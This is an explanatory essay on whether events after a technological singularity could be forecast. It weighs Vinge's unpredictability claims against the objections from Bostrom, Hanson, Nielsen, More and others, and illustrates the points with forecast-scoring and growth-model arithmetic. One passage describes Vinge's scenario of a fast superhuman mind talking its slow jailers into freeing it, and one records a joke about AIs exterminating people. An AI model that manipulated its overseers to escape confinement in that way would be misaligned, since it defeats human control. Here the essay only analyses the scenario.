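# Whether the future stays predictable after a technological singularity, and whether merging with machines would preserve human foresight

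## What is being claimed, and what it means for the future to be predictable

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which people or their machines create intelligence greater than human, and the new minds then drive change faster than human minds could. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, claimed that people who live before the event cannot know what follows it. Some critics accept that such minds may come but see no reason why forecasting should stop. Others grant that nobody could foresee a superior mind's particular moves but think the results would be easier to foresee. Some people also hope that those who merge their thinking with machines would keep up with the change and so still be able to see what is coming. These positions conflict less often than they seem to, because their holders rarely say who is predicting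 or what would count as a successful prediction.

### How the word came to mean so many things

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at x = 0. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the term to technology. In a 1958 tribute to him, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation they had about accelerating technical change, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in the way people were used to. Vinge (1993) quotes this passage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* and says that von Neumann appears to have had ordinary progress in mind.

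In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

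Vinge put the two ideas together in his 1993 essay, which also circulates as *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity; without it, he expected only an abundance of technology that nobody properly absorbed. He named four ways to get there: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between a person and a computer, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations now reached the unknowable within decades rather than millions of years.

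Many readers took "singularity" in its mathematical sense, to mean that something must become infinite. Vinge later denied this. He had borrowed the term from general relativity as a metaphor for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description must replace it.

By the time Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, surveyed the literature, the word had nine meanings:

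- accelerating change
- technology that improves itself
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon
- a shift to a new form of organisation
- a crisis brought on by complexity
- the inflexion point at which growth begins to slow
- infinite progress, which few if any people think plausible

This section concerns the fifth, which in Sandberg's wording is that rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from our present limited knowledge and experience. He notes that even Vinge's essay mixes several of the nine. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, reports that the alignment community (researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) no longer uses the term much, no doubt partly because of this confusion over its meaning.

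The meanings can also conflict. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted singularity thinking into three logically distinct schools and observed that their core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends a growth curve for decades past the arrival of superhuman machines is forecasting a period that a strict believer in the horizon considers unpredictable.

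### The exchange of 1998

Much of the argument about the horizon goes back to one organised discussion. The economist Robin Hanson thought that talk about the singularity was too unfocused to examine critically, so he tried to hold people to Vinge's version. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did: Gregory Benford, David Brin, Damien Broderick, Nick Bostrom, Alexander Chislenko, Hanson himself, Peter McCluskey, Max More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Yudkowsky. Vinge answered each one, and an open debate followed from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

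Vinge was used to hearing that nobody could build a machine with human-level intelligence. These thirteen most often objected instead to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. His reply contains two versions of that claim, which need separate names.

The strong unpredictability claim is that nobody can know anything useful in advance about the world after a singularity. The weak unpredictability claim is that progress after a singularity would be less understandable in kind than past progress, though not wholly unknowable. Vinge summarized his position in two points, the second of which was the weak claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still found this claim very credible. He wrote that his intuition continued to favour the strong claim, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument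 for it and that a more level-headed picture had become increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. Refuting the strong claim would therefore not refute the weak one, which he was prepared to defend.

### Very fast change and superior minds do not add up to unpredictability

In his comment, the philosopher Bostrom separated three claims made under the one word. "Verticality" is the claim that technological change becomes extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the claim that there will be minds far better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. "Unpredictability" is the strong claim just described. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. If the first two came true and the third failed, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one whose nature Vinge had misjudged.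 Bostrom thought the choice was purely verbal, but worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) reprints the passage in which Bostrom doubts that the third claim would hold even if the other two did.

Very fast change can still be predictable. Sandberg reviews growth models in which knowledge X increases at the rate gX^φ, where g and φ are constants. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity in a finite time. For example, if φ is 2, X starts at 1, and g is 0.1 per year, then X = 1/(1 − 0.1t). X reaches 10 after nine years, 100 after 9.9 years, and infinity at year ten, and anyone who knows these values can calculate the whole course in advance.

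The same calculation shows why fast change still worries forecasters. After nine years, X is about 5 if the true g is 0.09 and 100 if it is 0.11, so varying g by a tenth either side of 0.1 changes the result by a factor of nineteen. Sandberg also points out that such a model stops being valid some time before X becomes infinite, as factors it omits take over. Fast change magnifies the forecaster's initial ignorance, which is a reason to expect worse forecasts but falls well short of proving that forecasting is impossible.

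Superintelligence does not entail unpredictability either. If a superintelligence were built to keep the world as it is, and succeeded, the future would be easier to forecast than it has ever been. If one instead did centuries of research in a year and used the results for a purpose its makers had written down beforehand, the first two claims would both be true and the outcome would still be broadly foreseeable. Neither case need be likely, since one consistent counterexample is enough to disprove an entailment. Anyone making the strong claim must therefore add, and argue for, the premise that a lesser mind can foresee nothing about what a greater mind brings about.

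Bostrom also worried that if the strong claim were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make a singularity go well, since nobody could anticipate how present actions would affect the world after it. That is a good reason to want strong evidence before accepting the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

Defining the singularity by unpredictability also makes it depend on who is forecasting and when. Bostrom (1997) made this point in *Re: Black Goo*, an email written a year before the exchange, in reply to someone who defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. He called the singularity "observer-moment relative" on that definition. If he found some way to make a meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, the singularity would not occur for him, even with runaway technology around him. It is cleaner to use "singularity" for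 the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the change that follows, and to leave the question of foresight open. Whether any such event will happen is a separate dispute. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the idea rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

### What it takes to call a future predictable

In his comment, the physicist Nielsen took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and pointed out that predictions are seldom certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would. On Nielsen's account, the future is predictable to the extent that someone can justify giving unequal probabilities to its possible outcomes, and completely unpredictable only if every outcome deserves the same probability.

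Nielsen replaces "unknowable" with "unpredictable", which loses the distinction between understanding something and predicting it. Sailors could predict tides long before anyone understood them, and Nielsen observed that understanding a thing does not guarantee being able to predict it. Vinge's weak claim is about understanding, so even if he is wrong about prediction, he could still be right that people would not grasp how the new things worked.

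The gain is that Nielsen's version can carry numbers. Meteorologists grade probability forecasts with the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, write 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't; the score is then

(forecast − outcome)²

and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whichever way things turn out, so 0.25 is the price of knowing nothing. If the event fails to happen, the forecast of 0.8 scores 0.64, and boldness has cost a good deal.

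Skill compares a forecaster with an uninformed baseline over many questions:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's mean score ÷ baseline's mean score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who matches the baseline has a skill of 0. Suppose a forecaster always says 0.8, and the events happen four times in five. The mean score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and the skill against a constant 0.5 is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. Now suppose the world changes so that the old signs are no longer informative and the events happen half the time, but the forecaster keeps saying 0.8. The mean score rises to 0.34 and the skill drops to −0.36, so keeping the old confidence is now worse than always saying 0.5.

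A fair baseline spreads its probability equally over mutually exclusive outcomes. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each is graded as a separate yes-or-no question. A forecaster who knows only this will give each outcome a probability of 1/3, for a mean score of about 0.22. Against a baseline that gives each outcome 0.5, that is a skill of 0.11, which comes from logic and not from any knowledge of the future. Whoever poses the question has to fix the list of outcomes before anyone forecasts.

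In these terms, the strong claim is that no forecaster working before a singularity has positive skill in the long run on any question about the period after it. A single kind of question with dependable positive skill would be enough to refute it. The weak claim is harder to express in terms of skill, but roughly it means that skill would be lower than it was for past progress, or would run out sooner. Skill runs out at the forecaster's prediction horizon, which is the time ahead beyond which that forecaster does no better than an uninformed guess on a given kind of question.

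Some people use the word "unpredictable" without making either claim. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, defines the unpredictability of AI as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its goals. He adds that statistical predictions could still beat chance. He is denying that skill on such questions can reach 1 on the scale above, but it could still be high.

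### Whose forecast, from what date, about what

A horizon is relative to a forecaster. The forecaster may be an unaugmented person, with today's biological abilities and ordinary tools; an augmented human, whose thinking has been extended by a brain interface, a biological change, uploading (running a mind as software) or very close work with AI; or a machine. Chislenko proposed the name "Concept Horizon" in 1998 because a horizon implies an observer. He thought most people had already passed theirs, since hardly anyone had a working model of the civilisation they lived in.

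The date a forecast is made matters just as much. Vinge's wall limits forecasts made before the singularity. An augmented human living after it might forecast the following month well, which would be useful but would not show that anyone could have predicted that month in 1993. Arguments that merging with machines would preserve foresight can confuse these two kinds of forecast.

Then there is the subject of the forecast, where a single verdict of "predictable" or "unpredictable" hides the most.

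| Subject | An example, asked before a singularity |
| --- | --- |
| Physical limits | Will anyone have sent a signal faster than light? |
| Broad results | Will most of the energy in use come from the Sun? |
| Particular actions | Which design will a superintelligence choose for its first power station? |
| What life would feel like | What is it like to share memories with a thousand other minds? |

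Someone could have positive skill on the first question and none on the third. That would refute the strong claim as a universal statement, though it might not help someone deciding whether to train as an engineer. The fourth question has no outcome to mark as 1 or 0, so the Brier score does not apply to it. Bostrom conceded in his comment that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in this respect as we are to goldfish, but maintained that unaugmented humans might still usefully predict much of their behavior.

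## The case that events after a singularity cannot be predicted

The "opaque wall" that Vinge described in 1993 was first a practical problem for novelists. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, so they have to supply details that a general forecaster can leave out. Vinge wrote that galactic empires had once seemed to belong to a time after humans, and that now even interplanetary empires did. Presumably he meant that people would build greater minds before they settled the planets.

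Vinge's argument that events after a singularity cannot be predicted starts from how quickly different creatures solve problems. Animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each change in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines to run such experiments much faster still, and thought this would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. In an email debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney added that a machine's simulations could also be larger and more detailed than any a human mind can hold.

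All of this is a reason to expect fast change, but fast change can still be predictable. The case for unpredictability therefore has to rest on what the new minds would be like.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two kinds of greater-than-human mind. The first, which he called weak superhumanity, is a human-equivalent mind run at high speed. To show how hard it would be to confine one, he asked readers to imagine being held by jailers who thought a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the jailer. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years of thinking.

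A weakly superhuman mind would be hard to control, but people might still be able to understand it, because each of its thoughts is one that a person could have had. Someone reading a record of its reasoning could not keep up, but could in principle follow any single step.

Strong superhumanity is a difference in the quality of the mind. Vinge illustrated this by imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed. He thought a thousand years of dog life would not add up to any human insight, though a cleverly rewired dog mind might do better. He found it hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but he considered some abilities essential to it. Strongly superhuman minds could exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem.

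These features matter because, Vinge argued, our ideas of good and evil assume isolated, unchanging minds with limited communication between them. If two minds can merge for an afternoon and then separate, it isn't clear who made a promise that morning or who must keep it that evening. He believed the new era would seem strange even if people brought it about as cleverly and kindly as possible, because the idea of a lasting self would no longer apply.

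Vinge also thought that many speculations about superintelligence assume the weak kind, and that our "best guesses" about the post-singularity world would come from thinking about the strong kind. If some guesses about that world are better than others, it cannot be completely unpredictable. Getting from strong superhumanity to the strong unpredictability claim requires a further argument, and Vinge and others have offered three, often mixed together.

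### Whoever could predict a smarter mind would be as smart

Yudkowsky described the first argument in his 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he called it the strong claim of the "event horizon" school. He was not endorsing it, since he named Vinge as the school's advocate and listed himself under a different one. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves.

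The school is named after the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from inside which no light escapes. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis*, a wiki entry on a forum about reasoning and AI, uses this comparison to describe the view. The comparison is loose. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft* pointed out that physicists can predict what happens to an object crossing an event horizon, and that Vinge's 1993 essay mentions neither event horizons nor black holes.

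Yampolskiy gave the argument as a proof by contradiction. With its steps separated, it runs:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

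Step 2 needs two more conditions. With enough paper and time, a clerk could predict Deep Blue's next move by working through its program by hand, without being any good at chess, but the match would end long before the clerk finished. The argument is reasonable if step 2 also requires that the prediction arrive in time for the person to use it and come from the person's own thinking rather than from running a copy of the machine.

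People read step 5 too broadly. To match the superintelligence, the person has to predict all of its decisions, or at least enough of them to perform equally well. The contradiction therefore rules out complete prediction, but not predicting many decisions correctly or giving good odds on the rest. Yampolskiy accepts this, since he allows for statistical predictions that beat chance. The word "all" is necessary in the title of the later journal version, which, as *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists it, refers to accurately predicting "All Actions" of a smarter agent.

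The proof does not rule out predicting a superintelligence's choices with imperfect but substantial accuracy. If a superintelligence repeatedly chooses between two options, a person might name the right one nine times in ten, giving the named option a probability of 0.9 each time. The person's mean Brier score would be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Someone who gave each option a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25, so the person's skill score relative to that baseline would be 0.64.

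Those who think events after a singularity cannot be predicted can answer that even if we predicted nine in ten of a greater mind's decisions, the tenth would be the important one. A beginner watching Deep Blue could predict that it would recapture a lost queen, but not the quiet move that won the game six turns later. It's quite plausible that we would fail mostly on the decisions where the greater mind had its advantage. That would be a serious loss of foresight about particular actions, but Yudkowsky and others have argued that the results of those actions may be easier to predict.

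If the argument works at all, it applies to any gap in ability, not just the gap between humans and superhuman minds. A club player cannot predict every move of a grandmaster, and a first-year student cannot predict every line of a great mathematician's next proof. People have always lived among others who were better than they were at something, and have still been able to foresee some things about the future.

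Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between what a predictor believes before and after seeing an event. As a simple heuristic, he suggests that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent being predicted. This is probably right for complex, unfamiliar problems, but it can't be a general law, because how much a greater mind can surprise us depends on how much room the problem leaves for improvement. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful adult already knows how to force a draw, and an opponent a million times more intelligent couldn't change that.

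He also draws on results about computation. Rice's theorem states that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. Stephen Wolfram argued that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to find out what they will do than to run them. These results have the same limits as the proof. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out analysing a particular one. Both results also apply to some very simple programs, so they aren't specific to intelligent ones. Yampolskiy himself cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible systems become predictable when their small details are ignored.

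*Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (2008) gives a different formal result, which depends more on the observer. In its model, an observer tries to predict an entity's next state from its present state and the state of its surroundings. If the entity is intelligent enough relative to the observer, then either it will appear contradictory, so that the observer cannot predict its next state, or its surroundings are not deterministic. The proof uses the pigeonhole principle, that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. As a rough illustration, suppose an observer can distinguish only ten kinds of situation, but the entity responds to a thousand. The observer will see the entity do different things in what look like identical circumstances. Even so, the observer could count how often each response occurs and give useful odds on the next one.

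A better version of the first argument is that we could not even list the options. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital, a website on mathematics and AI alignment, on this point. An agent is "strongly cognitively uncontainable" if it knows facts we don't and can use them to form strategies we would not recognise in advance as successful. The supporting evidence is that people of the tenth century could not have anticipated the strategies open to people of the twentieth, even though both had the same kind of brain.

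This argument goes further than the proof because it casts doubt on the questions forecasters ask as well as their answers. Someone in the year 950 who tried to list every way to destroy a city would have left out the atomic bomb, however carefully they assigned probabilities to the items on the list. But they could still have asked whether anyone would be able to destroy a city in a day, and answered yes or no. Unimagined strategies are therefore a strong reason to distrust detailed lists, but a weaker reason to distrust broad questions, which may cover outcomes that nobody can imagine.

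### We would stand to them as animals stand to us

Vinge relied most openly on comparison with other animals. When he asked what would happen a month or two after the first superhuman mind, he said that he had only analogies, and pointed to the rise of humankind. Put as an argument:

1. Other animals cannot understand or foresee human affairs, because their minds are of the wrong kind.
2. Strongly superhuman minds would stand to human minds as human minds stand to those of other animals.
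3. Therefore humans could not understand or foresee the affairs of strongly superhuman minds.

The comparison with animals has some force. Humans are the only known case of a far more capable mind appearing among lesser ones, and other animals could not have predicted farms or cities. The comparison would also explain why we might be overconfident. A goldfish doesn't notice that it fails to understand banking, and we might be just as unaware of what we were missing.

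The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which Vinge described differently at different times. In a post of 19 September 1998, which Finney and colleagues include in their selection, he compared the likely change to the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, "or a goldfish", followed by a smiling face. By 2007 he was using a flatworm instead. The choice of animal matters because a chimpanzee might learn which keeper brings the food and when, while a flatworm has very little ability to form expectations. Nobody has a way to measure which animal is the right one, so we cannot use the comparison to determine how much foresight we would lose.

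The dog thought experiment is Vinge's best support for premise 2. It makes it plausible that speed alone does not turn one kind of mind into another, and that there was some threshold between dogs and humans. This doesn't show that there is a second threshold above humans, though it would be equally rash to assume that there is none. In the known replies to the comparison, Finney argued that insects do anticipate the human behaviour that concerns them, and Hanson argued that a creature with abstract language differs from a goldfish in the respect that matters.

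Vinge's own essay is also hard to reconcile with premise 2. It describes several ways in which a strongly superhuman mind would differ from his, including the copying and merging, whereas a goldfish cannot describe how humans differ from it. He might reply that he described such a mind only from the outside and that its thoughts would remain inaccessible to us. That is fair, but it supports only the weak unpredictability claim.

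### Our models fit human minds and would fail outside that range

The third argument doesn't depend on how far the new minds are above us. It depends on how different the conditions are:

1. Our models of society work because of certain facts about human minds and their circumstances.
2. Many of those facts would not hold for strongly superhuman minds.
3. A model is unreliable outside the conditions that made it work.
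4. Therefore our models of society would be unreliable in a world that such minds run.

Population is a simple case. Demographers can forecast the number of ten-year-olds a decade from now because they can count today's babies. A mind that copied itself every hour, with each copy doing the same, would become 1,024 minds in ten hours, and they might all merge back into one before the census. It would be difficult to say how many citizens there were, and therefore to calculate the average income or decide what counted as a majority.

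Yudkowsky made a broad version of this argument in his comment for the 1998 exchange. He thought that people who imagine life after a singularity take the present world as a default and change one or two things. He argued that these defaults, traced back far enough, come from evolution, the macroscopic laws of physics, or the game theory of mortal beings, none of which would remain a guide. He proposed testing any claim about life after a singularity by whether one could program the argument for it into an AI that starts with no assumptions.

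He gave a reason in each case. Evolution has shaped what living things want and do, but a superintelligence could override that influence. For physics, he used the example of a basketball in flight. The ball's particles could in principle carry out an enormous amount of computation, but they do the equivalent of one simple calculation, the ball's path. He expected a superintelligence to simulate the ball and use the rest of the computing power for something else. The familiar regularities about solid objects would then be of little use, because few solid objects would remain in their familiar form.

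He mostly asked questions about game theory. He asked whether superhuman agents would have conflicting goals, whether resources would be limited, and whether there would even be more than one agent, but he did not answer. These questions show that we don't know whether the conditions for applying game theory would hold, though the theory itself could still be sound.

A correct model can be useless for forecasting if we don't know whether its conditions hold. Suppose we want to know whether superhuman minds will trade energy with one another. Game theory might justify a probability of 0.9 if several independent minds compete for scarce energy, and 0.1 otherwise. If we think the condition is as likely as not, the forecast is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is no better than a guess made without game theory. If we later found grounds to think the condition 80% likely, the forecast would rise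 to 0.74. Further evidence can therefore reduce this kind of ignorance.

The third argument is the most convincing, because anyone can see its mechanism at work in small cases. An economic model fitted to one set of institutions often does badly under another. But the argument's conclusion covers only our models of society, and only those that depend on the facts that change. The strong unpredictability claim also requires that no other model would help, which the basketball example makes doubtful. Yudkowsky could say what a superintelligence would do with the ball only because he relied on fundamental physics and assumed that such a mind would want more computing power. He answered the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", the Zen reply that rejects a question, but he also made bold forecasts, writing that human society would not survive the singularity and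 imagining the Earth and Sun reshaped into computing elements.

When a model fails, people may find a more general one, as Vinge's metaphor from relativity allowed. Losing our present models would then leave us with a lot of work, but the work would still be possible.

### Vinge's retreat, and his return to stronger language

By 1998 Vinge was defending only the weak claim. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. He had some reasons for his contrary intuition but acknowledged that several assumed superhuman minds would resemble distributed systems, in which many computers work together as one.

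Vinge then described a milder possibility that he had come to take more seriously. Most of what happens in a human mind happens outside awareness, and perhaps the same would be true of a superhuman mind on a larger scale. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a human intellect, supported by a vast unconscious apparatus that gathered and compared information. From outside, it would be rather like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, which he found "fairly imaginable". We might understand what kind of decision it was making and still have no idea why it chose as it did.

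Damien Sullivan, another commentator, thought this already described large companies. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and a chief executive with an ordinary human mind bases decisions on more prior work than any human could do. He suggested that, in that sense, the singularity had already happened or was under way. People do make forecasts about companies, so if he was right, a mind can accomplish superhuman things without being impossible to predict. Vinge did not go that far. He still expected a greater change than at any earlier technological horizon, because human minds had been flexible enough to cope with those. He added that augmented participants might adapt to the new change easily.

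On 16 September Hanson complained to the list that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come once there were superhumans. This was a little unfair, since Vinge also claimed that the changes would be harder to understand than past ones. But Hanson had noticed an important problem with the weak claim, which is easier to defend partly because it is so much more modest. Vinge also never said how to measure whether progress had become less understandable in kind.

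Nine years later, Vinge returned to stronger language in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), his notes for a talk on long-term thinking. He wrote that events after a singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He added that this made long-term thinking impractical almost by definition, so he spent the talk on futures in which no singularity occurs. He gave no new argument there for the comparison, which vividly summarizes the intuition he had admitted in 1998 he could not prove.

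Vinge did not keep strictly to it either. In the same notes he remarked that space settlement would probably matter in singularity scenarios too, "embedded in inconceivabilities". According to the summary by the Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, he expected AIs to be wise enough to keep humans as a backup, since humans can function without massive connectivity. The host asked how long AIs would be clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them. "About four hours," Vinge said. He was presumably joking, but he had still predicted how superhuman minds would treat us and given a reason.

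Vinge was open about the inconsistency. He told the 1998 list that he liked to speculate about the post-human world, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. His speculation doesn't refute his view that this world is unknowable, but it does suggest that even the best-known advocate of that view found some guesses more credible than others.

### Whether anyone could steer what they cannot foresee

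Bostrom objected that the strong claim would leave nobody any reason to try to steer a singularity. A possible reply is that people can shape the starting conditions of a process without foreseeing its results. Vinge made a similar point in 1993. He wrote that small things set off even the largest avalanche, and that because we will be the ones to set off the singularity, we have some freedom to make it less harmful. He conceded that it may not be clear what the right nudge is.

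The reply works only if the strong claim is false. Parents educate a child without knowing what career the child will follow, because they expect education to improve the child's chances. Similarly, someone who gives one design for a superintelligence a 0.6 chance of a good outcome and another design 0.5 has a reason to choose the first. If the strong claim were true, no evidence could justify the difference between those numbers, and they would have no reason to prefer either design. Anyone who shapes the starting conditions for the sake of what comes later is relying on some foresight, however slight. Even an avalanche is foreseeable in outline, since everyone knows that the snow will go downhill even though nobody can say where each block will stop.

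A believer in the strong claim could still act for the sake of what happens before the singularity. Delaying it by ten years would give people ten more years of ordinary life, which they can roughly foresee. But this is only a reason to delay the singularity and doesn't help anyone decide how to arrange it.

The weak claim allows much more foresight. Yampolskiy concluded that unpredictability makes perfectly safe AI impossible, but people can still aim for safer AI because they can predict some things about the systems they design. In practice, Vinge took much the same position. He told Hanson that if the transition came slowly, speculating about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death, and he hoped for a slow transition because he thought it would be far safer.

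## The case that forecasting would go on as before

Robin Hanson ended his 1998 comment on Vinge by rejecting the idea of a wall across the future, writing that "our vision just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". He agreed that the next century would probably bring a wider variety of minds, including uploaded humans who thought faster and altered themselves, and he allowed that these might add somewhat to the uncertainty forecasters already face.

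At a wall, forecasters would lose all their skill on every kind of question at one date, whereas in a fog their skill would decline gradually and last longer on some questions than on others. Present-day forecasting looks like the fog. Demographers can predict fairly well how many pensioners a country will have in thirty years, but they can say almost nothing about who will govern the country then.

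Hanson also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many smart people who might otherwise have thought seriously about the period. Sandberg had made the same complaint. He compared "we cannot predict anything about the post singularity world" to a believer's "It is the Will of God", because both end the inquiry. According to Hanson, many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people who attempted such analysis. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans, but Vinge didn't. The claim that the period is unknowable could still be true even if it discouraged research, but if it put off people who might have tried to forecast the period, the shortage of good forecasts is only weak evidence that good forecasts are impossible.

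### The dispute narrows to timing

In *Singularity* (1998), a message to the Extropians list, Hanson wrote that Vinge's replies had mostly satisfied him that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Hanson found it hard to object to the weak claim, and thought the remaining dispute was about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years of improving technology could produce superhuman minds and a world we would find very difficult to envision. But Vinge expected the first such minds within decades, and a change of that size within a few years of their arrival.

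Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when the processors that do the thinking get faster, and he saw two problems. First, progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Second, computers became enormously faster during the twentieth century, but the world economy did not grow much faster.

Hanson also had a more general reason. If smarter or faster minds make some kinds of work cheaper, output rises once, but it need not grow faster afterwards. Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year and a new machine raises its output by a fifth. Growth jumps that year, but may return to 3% the next. For growth to keep accelerating, each improvement has to make the next one easier, and Hanson thought the reverse was common. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so the twentieth year of schooling adds less than the second. Computers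 had made chip designers more capable for decades, but chips had not improved at a faster rate, because the design problems got harder as well.

Finney (1998) replied that computers might contribute little until their total power rivalled that of all human brains, and a great deal after that. He expected them to reach this threshold within a few decades. Hanson answered that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current pace, the economy would double perhaps every two years. He wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

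At 3% annual growth, an economy takes about 23 years to double. If it doubled every two years instead, it would grow 32-fold in a decade, which would take about 117 years at 3%. Suppose that a forecaster's skill on some question runs out once the economy has doubled. The prediction horizon for that question would shrink from 23 years to two, even if the forecaster's methods stayed the same. Not every horizon would shrink like this, since harvests and elections would presumably still follow the calendar. But Hanson could be right that the uncertainty would be of the usual kind, and people could still see only about a tenth as far ahead on some questions.

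Finney also worried about what he called "social shear", in which laboratories produce new ideas far faster than society can absorb them. Hanson thought economic growth had long worked this way. There have always been more ideas than people could implement, and how fast they can absorb changes has long been a limit on growth.

### Slow partners and friction

Max More, a philosopher and a leading figure in the Extropian movement, made that limit the centre of his case. To change the world, a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them slower than it. It would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. Even if such a mind appeared suddenly, More expected its effects to be continuous, and he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". As a precedent, he cited computers, which businesses used for decades before they saw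 much gain in productivity, because they first had to reorganise their work.

Experiments that can't be hurried limit how much a faster mind can speed up research. Suppose a project takes ten years, nine spent thinking and one on such experiments. A mind that thinks a million times faster would finish the thinking in about five minutes, but the project would still take just over a year. If the experiments took five of the ten years, the project would take five years.

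This argument is weak where it assumes that the slow part stays as it is. A better scientist often needs fewer experiments, and a mind with its own factories doesn't have to persuade others to let it use theirs. More made an exception for a world in which advanced robotics and nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) arrive before superintelligence. Sandberg gave a reason to think that nobody could do without partners for long. As knowledge grows, people have to specialise, so a small group will lack some of the know-how it needs. He guessed that the smallest group that could keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy in size. But his guess was about humans, and a mind that can copy itself might supply its own specialists.

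The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar point in the language of equations. He wrote that a simple "resistive term" makes any singularity non-singular, and that there is always such a term. He meant that nothing works perfectly. Power supplies fail, equipment has glitches, and people who have been left behind may attack those who have gone ahead.

In the earlier example, X grows at the rate 0.1X² per year and reaches infinity in year ten. If we subtract a resistive term of 0.001X³ from that rate, X levels off at 100 instead. If the term is a tenth as large, X levels off at 1,000. A forecaster who saw only the early growth could hardly tell the two cases apart, because X reaches 10 after 9.2 years with the larger term and 9.0 years with the smaller one. Benford's point is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but it gives little help in locating it.

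Vinge disagreed with Benford only about whether superhuman minds would depend on the rest of humanity. Benford thought they would need it to command physical power, while Vinge found it plausible that they would soon have their own infrastructure.

Benford also expected most people to take no part in a singularity and to barely notice it. Nielsen described a milder possibility, in which superintelligent machines occupy niches that people don't compete for, much as humans and bacteria both flourish on Earth. People might remain as predictable or unpredictable as before in the areas of life they kept. Vinge also thought this plausible and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star for its higher data rates, though he worried that second- and third-rate superhumans might stay behind with humans. An unaugmented person in such a world could go on forecasting human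 affairs as before, but only because the new minds had little effect on them.

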